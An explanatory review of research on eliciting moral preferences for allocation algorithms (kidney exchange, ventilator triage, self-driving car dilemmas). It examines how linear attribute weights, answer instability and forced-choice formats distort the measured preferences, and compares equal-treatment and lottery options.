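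The study used conjoint analysis to estimate an average marginal component effect for each attribute. For age, this is the probability that young characters survive minus the probability that old characters survive, averaged over everything else that varied. The result was 0.49, meaning that respondents chose the young side in roughly three out of four dilemmas that set young against old. Because the other attributes varied at random, they should not systematically favour either side. The estimate measures how much an attribute shifted choices across the cases the website generated, whether or not respondents reached those choices by adding up weights.

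However, very different patterns of judgement can produce the same average. Awad and colleagues note that respondents could weigh all nine attributes or follow a simple rule such as "let the car always go onward". Someone who follows that rule spares young and old about equally often, because chance determines who is in the car's path. If a quarter of respondents did this, an overall effect of 0.49 would mean an effect of about 0.65 among the rest.

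An average effect can also hide that an attribute counts in a person's favor in some cases and against them in others. For example, being young might raise a pedestrian's chance of survival by 0.6 when everyone crosses legally and lower it by 0.2 when everyone crosses illegally. If the two situations are equally common in the survey, the average effect is 0.2, which describes neither situation. If only one case in ten involves illegal crossing, the average is 0.52, even though respondents' preferences are the same. The average effect therefore depends partly on how often the researcher included each situation.

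Differences between countries were a problem in practice. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and found three broad groups. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in one made up largely of Latin American countries. The team also compared nearly half a million respondents by age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, but none of these divided them into groups with opposite preferences. Because the respondents had chosen to visit the website, the averages may not represent their countries.

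The kidney scores have a similar weakness, since they pool the answers of 289 people. The same group weights could come from people who all weigh the attributes in roughly the same way, or from some who care only about age and others only about drinking.

### Three assumptions behind the weights

A designer who uses attribute weights to describe a particular person's values assumes that the listed attributes are the only ones that matter to the person, that their contributions add up, and that the person has a definite preference about each pair.

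*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* provides some of the best evidence on all three, because its researchers asked people to explain their choices. In 2024, they interviewed 20 Americans online and asked each to imagine joining a hospital committee writing new rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first discussed which attributes should count, then thought aloud while making three choices between patients. The last two choices described each patient by six attributes.

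#### The list of attributes is complete

Several interviewees wanted more information before deciding, and said it might change their answer. Others made their own assumptions about what was missing. One chose a patient who would gain only ten years of life because, if this patient had a child, ten years could be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". The profile gave a number of dependents but not their ages. In a statistical model, this choice would count as evidence about the weight of dependents or life expectancy, even though it rested on a guess about a child's age. Another respondent, or the same one on another day, might guess differently.

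The interviewees also disagreed about what the listed attributes meant. Some saw a long wait as a sign of medical urgency, some as a measure of how long a patient had suffered on dialysis, and some as a place in a queue that a hospital must respect to be fair. A single weight for waiting time combines these reasons, even though they would have different implications for a patient who has waited a long time but is in good health.

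#### The contributions add up

Adding weighted attributes assumes that each extra unit of an attribute counts the same as the last. It also assumes that the weight of one attribute doesn't depend on the others. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy", which argues against both adding the attributes' contributions and treating their weights as independent.

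Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or weighed factors non-linearly in other ways. One didn't distinguish between one dependent and two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis survive for five to ten years on average, so this threshold probably came from the briefing.

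Others made one attribute's importance depend on another. Two interviewees thought child dependents mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough to make that likely. A third gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the patients in the first were more alike in other respects.

Even so, when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, most participants said that giving each attribute a priority weight was closest to what they did. They could say which attributes weighed more, but not by how much. Some seemed to confuse the method they had used with the one they would recommend as policy, so these self-descriptions are weaker evidence than the reasons they gave while choosing.

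Keswani and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when a researcher fits linear weights to the choices of people who don't use such weights. Some simulated respondents followed if-then rules, some let attributes interact, and some relied on attributes that the researcher had not listed. The fitted weights predicted choices less accurately as the number of interactions or missing attributes grew. Active learning, which uses a respondent's earlier answers to pick the most informative next question, did not reliably help. When the model was badly wrong, it did about as well as picking questions at random. More data can help a researcher find the linear weights that best describe a person, but those weights may still describe the person poorly.

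#### The person has a definite preference

Six of the 20 interviewees expressed doubt about their judgements. Four changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that a patient's working hours should not matter, but later treated them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. The researchers had chosen the last two comparisons because many participants in an earlier study answered them inconsistently, so these figures probably overstate how often people are unsure about ordinary pairs.

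When people must choose between two patients, their answers count as preferences even if they are undecided. If undecided people chose at random, this would add noise to the weights without favouring either patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this with 15 questions about who should receive a kidney. They required 60 people to choose a patient and gave another 62 the option of flipping a coin. The second group used the coin for 275 of its 930 answers. When these people did choose, they picked the more popular patient 89% of the time, compared with 83% in the forced group.

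Those percentages allow a rough estimate of how undecided people answer when forced to choose. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient about 71% of the time. Undecided people therefore had some preference, but not a clear one. The forced format records these answers in the same way as clear preferences, and the two can't be told apart from the weights afterwards.

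Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, put these concerns into a formal model in which one person holds several priorities that may conflict. They prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models cover only the special case where indecision amounts to random variation and every priority can be applied to a pair without reference to other cases. Some moral priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions. For example, a respondent might want older patients as a group to receive a reasonable share of the kidneys. Whether the 70-year-old should get this kidney then depends on who received the others, which the respondent isn't told. Flanigan and Si show that some priorities of this kind can't be detected from the answers, however many pairs a person judges. They suggest asking people about such priorities directly.

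### How sincere answers produce the wrong weight

The method can fail when a respondent's preferences involve a threshold, even if everyone is careful and honest. Suppose a respondent thinks that having dependents is worth as much as six extra years of life, however many there are. She answers two questions.

- Patient A has one dependent and would gain 10 years, while patient B has none and would gain 14. She chooses A, because 10 + 6 is more than 14.
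- Patient C has one dependent and would gain 12 years, while patient D has two and would gain 10. She chooses C, because both have dependents and C would live longer.

A linear model must give every dependent the same value, say $b$ years of life. Her first answer requires $10+b>14$, so $b$ must be more than 4. Her second requires $12+b>10+2b$, so $b$ must be less than 2. No value satisfies both, so the model can only treat one of her answers as a mistake, even though she would give the same two answers every time.

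If the researcher compromises on three years per dependent, the algorithm gets both cases wrong. It scores B above A, 14 to 13, and D above C, 16 to 15. The error gets worse outside the range of the survey. A patient with five dependents who would gain 5 years scores 20, and beats a patient with no dependents who would gain 18. The respondent would have chosen the second patient, by 18 to 11.

The estimate also depends on which pairs the respondent sees. A survey that mostly compares patients with no dependents to patients with one will produce a weight close to six years, while one that mostly compares patients with one dependent to patients with two will produce a weight close to zero. The kidney-exchange study could not have revealed this problem because each attribute in its eight profiles had only two values, and any two points lie on a straight line. The problem would appear if a designer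 added more ages or drinking levels, which Freedman and colleagues say a real exchange would need.

### Processing attributes before adding them

The researchers behind the interviews later built models that allow for such rules. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, split a decision into two steps. A person first edits each attribute, for instance by ignoring it or reducing it to "none" and "any", and then combines the edited values. In the version closest to Bradley–Terry, the formula becomes

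$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\sum_k \left[h_k(A_k)-h_k(B_k)\right],$$

where $h_k$ is an editing rule that the model learns from the person's choices. The ordinary linear model is the special case $h_k(x)=\beta_k x$. For the respondent above, the rule for dependents would equal 0 for none and the same positive number for one, two or five. A more flexible version lets the editing rule for one attribute depend on the value of another.

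Cousins and colleagues tested the new models on the answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected from 55 people, fitting a separate model to each person. For the 15 people in the first study, the new models and a standard linear model both predicted 90% of the choices held back for testing. For the 40 people in the second study, the new models predicted 90% and the linear model 89%. The difference was larger for simulated people who followed known rules: the new models predicted 89% of their choices and the linear model 85%.

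So a linear model can predict choices nearly as well as a two-stage model while misrepresenting the reasons for them. In the two-stage model for one participant in the first study, having one dependent rather than none made a large difference, a second dependent added little, and years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. The linear model captured neither pattern, yet its accuracy was 76%, compared with 78% for the two-stage model.

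The linear version may be good enough if an algorithm only has to predict answers to more questions like those in the survey. It becomes risky when actual patients fall outside the survey's range, or when a hospital has to justify a decision by pointing to the weights. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the learned rules or recognise them as their own. Testing this would be more useful than raising accuracy by another percentage point. Even the better model failed to predict about a fifth of that participant's choices. Without repeated questions, it is hard to tell how many of those errors come from a missing rule and how many from the participant answering the same question differently on different days.

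## Whether people give the same answer twice

Asking people the same question more than once shows how much of a model's error could come from their own inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues repeated questions about pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of them appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' sides and reordered the attributes so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs.

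The team recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Half of the repeated pairs in each study were easy by design. Almost everyone chose the same patient in these, and individuals stuck with their own usual choice about 99% of the time. Four of the other pairs really did divide the participants. On those four, people departed from their most frequent answer between 10% and 14% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%.)

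These averages combine people who always gave the same answer with people whose answers were close to random. In the contested choice between the childless drinker and the sober parent with two serious crimes, 12 of the 19 participants chose the same patient every time, while four made their usual choice only 60–70% of the time. In the larger study, only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated pair consistently.

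Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers. In the larger study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. For one pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. A better explanation is that they found the decision close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's attribute weights and used them to score both patients. In the contested pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). But close pairs also reveal the most about how a person trades one attribute against another.

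### Stable answers and stable models

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger study with eight attributes per patient. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. People who keep coming back and pass every attention check are probably more careful than most, so the general public may be less consistent.

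Keswani and colleagues measured response stability and what they call model stability. A respondent who attends three sessions sees each repeated pair six times. If she chooses patient A five of those times, her response stability for that pair is 83%.

Model stability uses all 60 answers in a session. The researchers fit one model to her answers on Monday and another to her answers on Friday, then have both predict her choices for 10,000 random pairs. If the models agree on 85% of the pairs, and chance alone would make them agree on 50%, her model stability is

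$$\frac{0.85-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.70.$$

A respondent can give the same answer twice even if the model of her preferences changes. She might care most about waiting time on Monday and about years of life gained on Friday, yet choose patient A both times because A is ahead on both criteria. Her answer might also change while her weights stay the same, if the repeated pair is nearly a tie for her.

Response stability overstates how consistent people are when they see a pair of patients only a few times, because whichever patient they choose more often counts as their usual answer. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would score 66% on average after six presentations and 59% after 20.

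The models fitted to a person's answers can change between sessions even if the person's preferences don't, because 60 answers are too few to determine the person's weights precisely. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions still disagreed on 11–12% of pairs, compared with 19–20% for the actual participants. So more than half of the apparent change in people's models could have come from the method, and random mistakes in their answers could account for some of the rest.

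Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that models of the same person in different sessions agreed only five to seven percentage points more often than models of different people. But when comparing different people, they fitted each model to all of a person's sessions, whereas when comparing a person's sessions, they fitted each model to only one. The models of different people are more precise because they use more data, so the real difference is probably larger.

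Unstable people are also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on each measure and trained a separate model on each person's answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because if a person contradicts her own preference 15% of the time, even a model that captured her preference perfectly would mispredict 15% of her answers. However, in three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also tended to grow as more questions passed since training, which slips at a constant rate would not cause.

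### Whether realistic cases are less reliable

Real patient files contain more attributes than a typical survey question, and the attributes often conflict, so realistic scenarios may produce less consistent answers. The upper end of the range was higher in the study with eight attributes (20%) than in the studies with four or five (14%), but this is weak evidence because the studies also used different recruitment companies, pairs and numbers of repetitions. In addition, Boerstler and colleagues only admitted people with an approval rating of at least 98% from earlier surveys.

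Comparisons within each study are more informative. Keswani and colleagues repeated two pairs in which the patients differed on all eight attributes, but seven of the eight favoured the same patient. In two other repeated pairs, the patients differed on only four attributes, with two favouring each patient. People were more consistent on the pairs with eight differences. Similarly, Boerstler and colleagues used an easy pair and contested pairs that all differed on all five attributes, and stability was 99% for the easy pair but 86–88% for the contested ones. Conflict between attributes, rather than the number of attributes that differ, seems to make people waver.

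People's answers to the most stylized scenarios are not especially unstable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, including the footbridge case, and repeated them about a week later with different names for the characters. People rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. On average, 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that such judgements were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality.

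The strongest evidence that people answer realistic questions less consistently comes from political science. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of political candidates and to answer simple questions about the same topics, such as which party they preferred. About a week later, people repeated 79.5% of their candidate choices and 87–97% of their answers to the simple questions. Clayton and colleagues attribute the gap to the trade-offs that real choices involve.

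The 14% rate in the kidney studies measures how often people departed from their usual answer, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with the share of people who reversed between two sessions. Two answers disagree when exactly one of them is a departure. If everyone departed 14% of the time, that would happen $2\times0.14\times0.86$, or 24%, of the time. The actual figure for the kidney pairs was probably nearer 20%, because some people were much steadier than others.

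| Study | What people judged | How often two answers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues | Easy kidney pairs | Under 2% (calculated) |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Contested kidney pairs | Roughly 20% (calculated) |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Sacrificial dilemmas | 14%, plus 11% who moved to or from the midpoint |
| Clayton and colleagues | Pairs of political candidates | 20.5% |
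| Clayton and colleagues | Simple political questions | 3–13% |

The kidney question appears in both the most and the least consistent groups, with the same format and amount of information. This suggests that realism makes answers less reliable mainly when it introduces a harder conflict. Extra facts that all favour one patient may even make answers more reliable. Clayton and colleagues' result fits this reading, since most people have held a party preference for years and can report it without trading anything off. Clayton and colleagues also found that neither the number of attributes nor the length of the wording noticeably affected the reliability of paired choices.

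None of these studies kept the conflict the same while making the case more realistic, so realism could still have a separate effect. They do suggest that contested pairs alone are not enough to judge a survey's reliability. If most of the decisions an algorithm makes are lopsided, people would answer a representative sample of them more consistently than they answer pairs a researcher picked to divide opinion.

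### What random flips do to a majority

Inconsistent answers may matter less for a policy based on the views of many people. Suppose 70 of 100 respondents prefer patient A and 30 prefer patient B, but everyone has a 15% chance of giving the opposite answer. Of the 70, 10.5 on average will report B. Of the 30, 4.5 will report A. The survey therefore finds 70 − 10.5 + 4.5 = 64 in favour of A. In general, if the true share is $p$ and the flip rate is $\tau$,

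$$\text{observed share}=p(1-2\tau)+\tau.$$

Flips pull every result towards 50%, but as long as the flip rate $\tau$ is below one half, they don't turn a majority into a minority on average. A designer who knows the flip rate can correct for this. If $\tau$ is 0.15 and the observed share is 64%, the corrected share is (0.64 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.70. The average effects from conjoint analysis are multiplied by $1-2\tau$, so at the same flip rate a true effect of 0.30 would appear as 0.21.

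A realistic flip rate, the probability $\tau$ that an answer differs from the respondent's underlying preference, is about 15%. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published political science surveys and showed each respondent the same pair again a few moments later. Agreement ranged from 73% to 81%, and none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition. If errors in the two answers are independent, the answers agree with probability $1-2\tau(1-\tau)$, so 75% agreement implies a flip rate of about 15%.

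Flipped answers distort individual profiles much more than averages. In the example, 36 people report preferring B, but 10.5 of them, or 29%, actually prefer A. If each person answers six different pairs with a 15% flip rate, only 38% will have all six preferences recorded correctly. This is a serious problem for a tool meant to learn one doctor's values, though it matters little for a public policy based on averages. Asking the same question three times and taking the more frequent answer would cut the error rate from 15% to 6%, and asking five times would cut it to under 3%, if the errors are independent.

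Boerstler and colleagues also argue that instability makes it hard to be certain which patient is preferred in one contested pair, where 52.9% of answers favoured patient A. The small sample is a better reason for doubt than random flips. With only 52 participants, a different sample could easily have shifted the result by five percentage points, whereas correcting for random flips at the observed rate would raise A's share to about 54%.

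### When the flips do not cancel out

The calculation assumes that people who prefer A are as likely to answer against their own preference as people who prefer B. Suppose 55% prefer A, but only weakly, and give the wrong answer 25% of the time, while the 45% who prefer B feel strongly and give the wrong answer 5% of the time. The survey would then show only 43.5% in favour of A, making the majority preference look like the minority one. Repeated answers would agree 75% of the time overall, about the same as if everyone had a 15% error rate. A designer who applied the standard correction would lower A's share to 41%, even further from the true 55%.

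This is plausible for kidney patients, since Boerstler and colleagues found that people change their answers more often when their preference is weak. The difference between easy and contested pairs also makes it a problem to use a single flip rate. Clayton and colleagues found that reliability varied little between pairs in the surveys they copied, except when they built artificially extreme pairs. The easy kidney pairs were extreme too, so the two findings may not conflict. But a designer whose survey mixes lopsided and close pairs should measure the flip rate separately for each kind.

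Comparisons between groups can mislead as well. If 70% of doctors and 70% of patients prefer A, but doctors give the opposite answer 5% of the time and patients 25%, measured support for A would be 68% among doctors and 60% among patients. A researcher could mistake this gap for a real difference in preferences. Clayton and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately in every group being compared.

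### Noise or a change of mind

Some inconsistency may be a good sign, since a respondent who thinks about a case for a few days and reaches a better view should change her answer. How a designer should handle inconsistency depends on its cause. The designer should average out random slips, use the latest answer after a considered change, and perhaps prefer the earlier answers if the respondent later got tired.

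Someone who changes her mind for a good reason should stick with the new answer when asked a third time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought back 241 of their participants for a third session. Those who had reversed their judgement of a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it in the third, compared with those who had not. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People are not always aware of why they change their minds, but because the new answers were also less stable, most of the reversals were probably not considered changes.

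The kidney data contain a weak sign of gradual change. If people only made random slips, models from two sessions would disagree equally often whether the sessions were two days or ten days apart. Keswani and colleagues found slightly more disagreement when the gap was longer (a correlation of −0.12 between model stability and time). Participants with stable answers also came to rely more heavily on the attribute that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have got bored and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show which.

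The people with the most stable answers may have used a shortcut, since a respondent can give perfectly stable answers by looking at one attribute and ignoring the rest. At the end of the study, these people rated more attributes as important than their choices reflected. This mismatch was somewhat larger for them than for less stable people, although the difference was only borderline significant. Excluding unstable respondents to get cleaner data might therefore remove the people who tried to consider everything.

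Keswani and colleagues suggest collecting people's reasons along with their choices, and telling them when their answers conflict. Researchers could show a respondent two of her contradictory answers and ask which one she stands by. This seems sensible, but feedback about people's values may change the values they express.

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave people random descriptions of their moral priorities and said they came from an AI model. Participants then chose between two kidney patients, one who would live longer and one who had more dependents. In one experiment with 322 participants, those told they cared more about life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, compared with 45% for those who received no feedback. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Telling people they cared more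 about dependents had no clear effect.

The other two experiments are reasons for caution. In a third experiment, with 369 participants, feedback about life expectancy, supposedly from an AI, raised the share only from 40% to 45%, which could easily be chance. The same feedback raised it to 60% when Chan and colleagues attributed it to "expert psychologists". In their first experiment, participants received the feedback after making ten choices, and it had no effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that these participants had already settled on a rule. The comparisons in that experiment were also simpler, so the timing may not fully explain the result.

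This kind of influence is a bigger problem for a survey than random flips, because it moves people in the same direction and a larger sample won't remove it. Repeating the questions after the feedback might not reveal it, since people could give the same altered answer each time. A designer who wants to show respondents a summary of their values should therefore collect a full set of choices first, and keep the answers from before and after the summary separate.

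## What changes when people may choose equal treatment or a lottery

A respondent who thinks age should not count may still choose the younger patient every time if the survey only lets her choose between patients. Repeating the question would not reveal her view. A scenario's realism depends partly on the answers it permits, because real policies have options, such as a lottery, that a forced choice leaves out.

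One option is to ignore an attribute. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* reports that a German ethics commission recommended in 2017 that self-driving cars make no distinction based on personal features such as age and gender. Another option is to draw lots, as hospitals in Pennsylvania did to decide which Covid-19 patients received the drug remdesivir (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021, *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*). A policy can also leave difficult cases to a person, as housing agencies do when they give caseworkers discretion.

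### An equal-treatment option for self-driving cars

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the Moral Machine could hardly detect a wish for equal treatment because it forced visitors to choose whom a car should spare. They analysed answers from 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and Britain. Everyone answered eight questions about how to program cars, each about a single attribute. One group had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally.

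Of the people forced to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. Of those given equal treatment as a third option, 97.9% chose it. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 86% of people would save women when forced to choose and yet prefer a car that ignores gender. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

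The phrase "treat equally" doesn't mention killing, which might have made it more attractive. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore changed the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted it to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it.

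In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, and the other also considered those people's age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9% of the votes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants had to accept or reject all three traits together. Someone who wanted to save children but hated the idea of ranking people by status would probably have rejected the second car too.

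### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that how researchers measure preferences can affect the results. They defended the original format because it measures how people weigh moral priorities against each other, whereas Bigman and Gray asked about each one in isolation. They added that visitors who thought age should not count could have decided on other grounds. If millions had done so, the estimated effect of age would have been close to zero.

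They mainly objected to the wording, arguing that treating children and elderly people equally sounds kind, but "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy. They noted that the more neutral wording in Bigman and Gray's second study reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Support for ignoring age, for example, fell from 77.3% to 61.1%. The second study also surveyed only Americans and used a different online panel, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

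Awad and colleagues then reported unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After judging the dilemmas, visitors could open a page with a slider for each preference. For example, the age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors could express indifference by moving it to the middle. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on their answers to the dilemmas. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the team data from 585,531 people.

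The sliders confirmed strong preferences for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who were crossing legally. Visitors most often chose the middle position for gender, fitness, swerving versus staying on course, and passengers versus pedestrians. The exception was social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues concluded that people would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their own choices.

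The sliders are useful evidence because they avoid the loaded wording, but their starting positions were not neutral. A visitor who had mostly saved children began with the slider set towards the baby and had to drag it to an unlabelled midpoint to express equality. The team repeated the analysis for each slider using only people who had moved it, but the starting point may still have influenced how far they moved it.

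The argument that visitors could have ignored age is less convincing. In the group that Bigman and Gray forced to choose, people who wanted equal treatment could have picked men or women at random. If nearly everyone had done so, the answers would have split almost evenly, but 87.7% saved women. People who are forced to choose evidently act on even a small preference.

The age results also show that either the two studies' participants differ or people answer the two kinds of question differently. Someone who ignores age contributes zero to the Moral Machine's average effect, and nobody can contribute more than 1. If 77% of visitors had ignored age, the effect could not have exceeded 0.23, less than half the reported 0.49.

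Bigman and Gray established that a forced choice cannot show whether people want an algorithm to use an attribute at all, and the reply to them established in turn that a pleasant-sounding third option can exaggerate support for ignoring it. Once people can express indifference, the two teams' results largely agree on gender, fitness and status but still disagree on age.

Researchers can also ask people directly which features to exclude. For *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (2022), Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked 525 people in Britain to name features that doctors should consider when ventilators run short, and features that would be wrong to consider. People most often excluded race (56%), gender (45%) and economic status (41%). For age, 81% said doctors should consider it and 19% said they should not. The instructions used age as an example,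 which probably raised both figures. Of the reasons people gave for why age mattered, 64% were medical, such as life expectancy or the chance of recovery, so many people might drop age if doctors had better information about prognosis.

### What "equal" leaves undecided

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people who choose the option to treat people equally mainly want impartiality. They use the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, under which a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration, such as the victims' personal characteristics, doesn't influence it. Impartiality rules out some reasons for a decision, but a programmer still needs a rule for what the car should do.

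Suppose a car is about to hit a mother and her child. If it stays on course, both die. If it swerves left, only the child dies, and if it swerves right, only the mother dies. Several rules ignore who these people are, but they recommend different actions:

- Never swerving kills both.
- Choosing at random among the three paths leaves a one-in-three chance that both die.
- Saving as many lives as possible means swerving, but doesn't say in which direction.
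- Choosing at random between the two swerves saves one life and gives mother and child the same chance.

A survey that only offers "treat them equally" would record supporters of all four rules as agreeing.

Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people to each judge nine scenarios in which a car had to kill one of two people who differed in age, gender or social status. Participants could choose the victim or choose a rule that ignored the difference. Each scenario offered one rule, which was inaction, random choice or alternating between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose inaction 76% of the time when it was available, random choice 67% and alternation 61%. They never compared the three rules with each other, so the percentages show how often they preferred each rule to choosing a victim.

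How often people chose the impartial option depended more on the attribute than on the rule. They chose it in 90% of the gender scenarios and 74% of the status scenarios, but only 41% of the age scenarios.

Age also matters to many people in hospital scenarios where they could toss a coin instead. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) asked 763 people in Britain to imagine being a doctor with one ventilator and two patients. They could treat either patient or toss a coin. When the patients were at least 16 years apart, 71–79% chose the younger one, even though the survey specified that both had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy.

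| Survey | Alternative to choosing by age | Share who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat both groups equally | 77% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide without considering personal features | 61% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Toss a coin for the ventilator | At most 29% |

These surveys differ in their participants, settings and wording, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. But support for ignoring age is lowest where respondents had to accept a definite procedure for deciding who lives, so the 77% probably doesn't reflect support for a lottery.

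### Lotteries when something is at stake

Bodenschatz and colleagues ran three studies with 935 people to find out how many would choose a lottery even when another option clearly did less harm. In the first, students at a German university earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. Some of them then decided whether one other participant or two others would lose all their earnings. They could also let a computer pick between these outcomes with equal probability. On average, 1.5 people lose their earnings under the lottery, compared with one if the decider chooses the smaller loss.

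Eighteen of 52 deciders (35%) chose the lottery when the decision was hypothetical, and 23 of 50 (46%) chose it when other people really could lose their money. Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that lotteries are more appealing when the consequences are real, but with so few people a gap of this size could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that many people still want a lottery when the decision costs somebody money. Deciders were not choosing it to avoid knowing who lost, because the instructions said they would find out.

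In the second study, 72 other students divided 100 points between the possible decisions according to how moral they thought each one was. Half gave the most points to the lottery, and 46% gave the most to taking one person's money. Bodenschatz and colleagues infer that the deciders had chosen the lottery for moral reasons and not to avoid deciding. The ratings show that people regard a lottery as morally respectable, but we can't tell from them why the deciders chose it, because the raters were different participants.

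The third study gave Americans two hypothetical cases. When a self-driving car had to kill one pedestrian or two, 31% of 389 people wanted it to choose at random. In the other case, an algorithm had to send the only available specialist to one of two Covid-19 patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Of 372 people, 51% chose a lottery, 32% saved the older patient and 17% saved the younger one. One obvious difference between the cases, among several, is that neither choice in the hospital case is clearly better. Some people may have chosen the lottery to give both patients a chance, and others because they didn't know whom to save.

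### Why people decline to choose

The kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues, in which one group could choose to flip a coin, helps separate these reasons. Undecided people lean towards the more popular patient when forced to choose, so a designer can't count each coin flip as half a vote for each patient.

McElfresh and colleagues use an invented vote to show how forcing a choice can change the winner. X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone must choose. If people may decline, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people decline. Splitting those seven evenly between X and Y makes Y the winner, by 8.5 to 7.5. No such reversal happened in their 15 kidney questions, but the forced answers could still be misleading. On one question, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, only 22 of 62 picked that patient and 35 preferred the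 coin flip.

The researchers turned several explanations into statistical models. In the simplest, people flip a coin when the patients are too similar. If $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ are the values a person places on giving the kidney to each patient, and $\lambda$ is the appeal of the coin, then

$$P(\text{flip})=\frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}+e^{u(A)-u(B)}+e^{u(B)-u(A)}}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a person flips a coin 58% of the time when the two patients' values are equal and 27% of the time when they differ by 2. Only the difference between the values matters in this model. In a second model, people flip because both patients have a strong claim, so raising both values by the same amount makes a flip more likely. A third model assumes that people feel torn unless one patient is better on every attribute.

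McElfresh and colleagues fitted these and other models to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once in 40 random pairs. The similarity model fitted best for 29 people, the strong-claims model for 22 and the torn-between-attributes model for nobody. A neural network, which does not explain why people flip, fitted best for 30. For another 11, the best fit was a model in which people flip when the patients are very different. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that the 20 answers per person used for fitting were too few to identify anyone's reason with confidence. The results are better evidence that people's reasons differ than of what any one person's reason was.

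### Different reasons call for different rules

If respondents treat a small difference as a tie, the algorithm should too. Wilkinson and colleagues found that 65% of people would toss a coin between patients aged 72 and 71, although most favoured the younger patient when the gap was large. A weighted sum can't reproduce this, because even a tiny weight on age lets one year decide between otherwise identical patients. The designer could ignore age gaps within a set margin and use another criterion, such as waiting time, to decide. Margins are awkward in a long list, however, because patients aged 60 and 65 might count as equal, and so might patients aged 65 and 70, but not patients aged 60 and 70.

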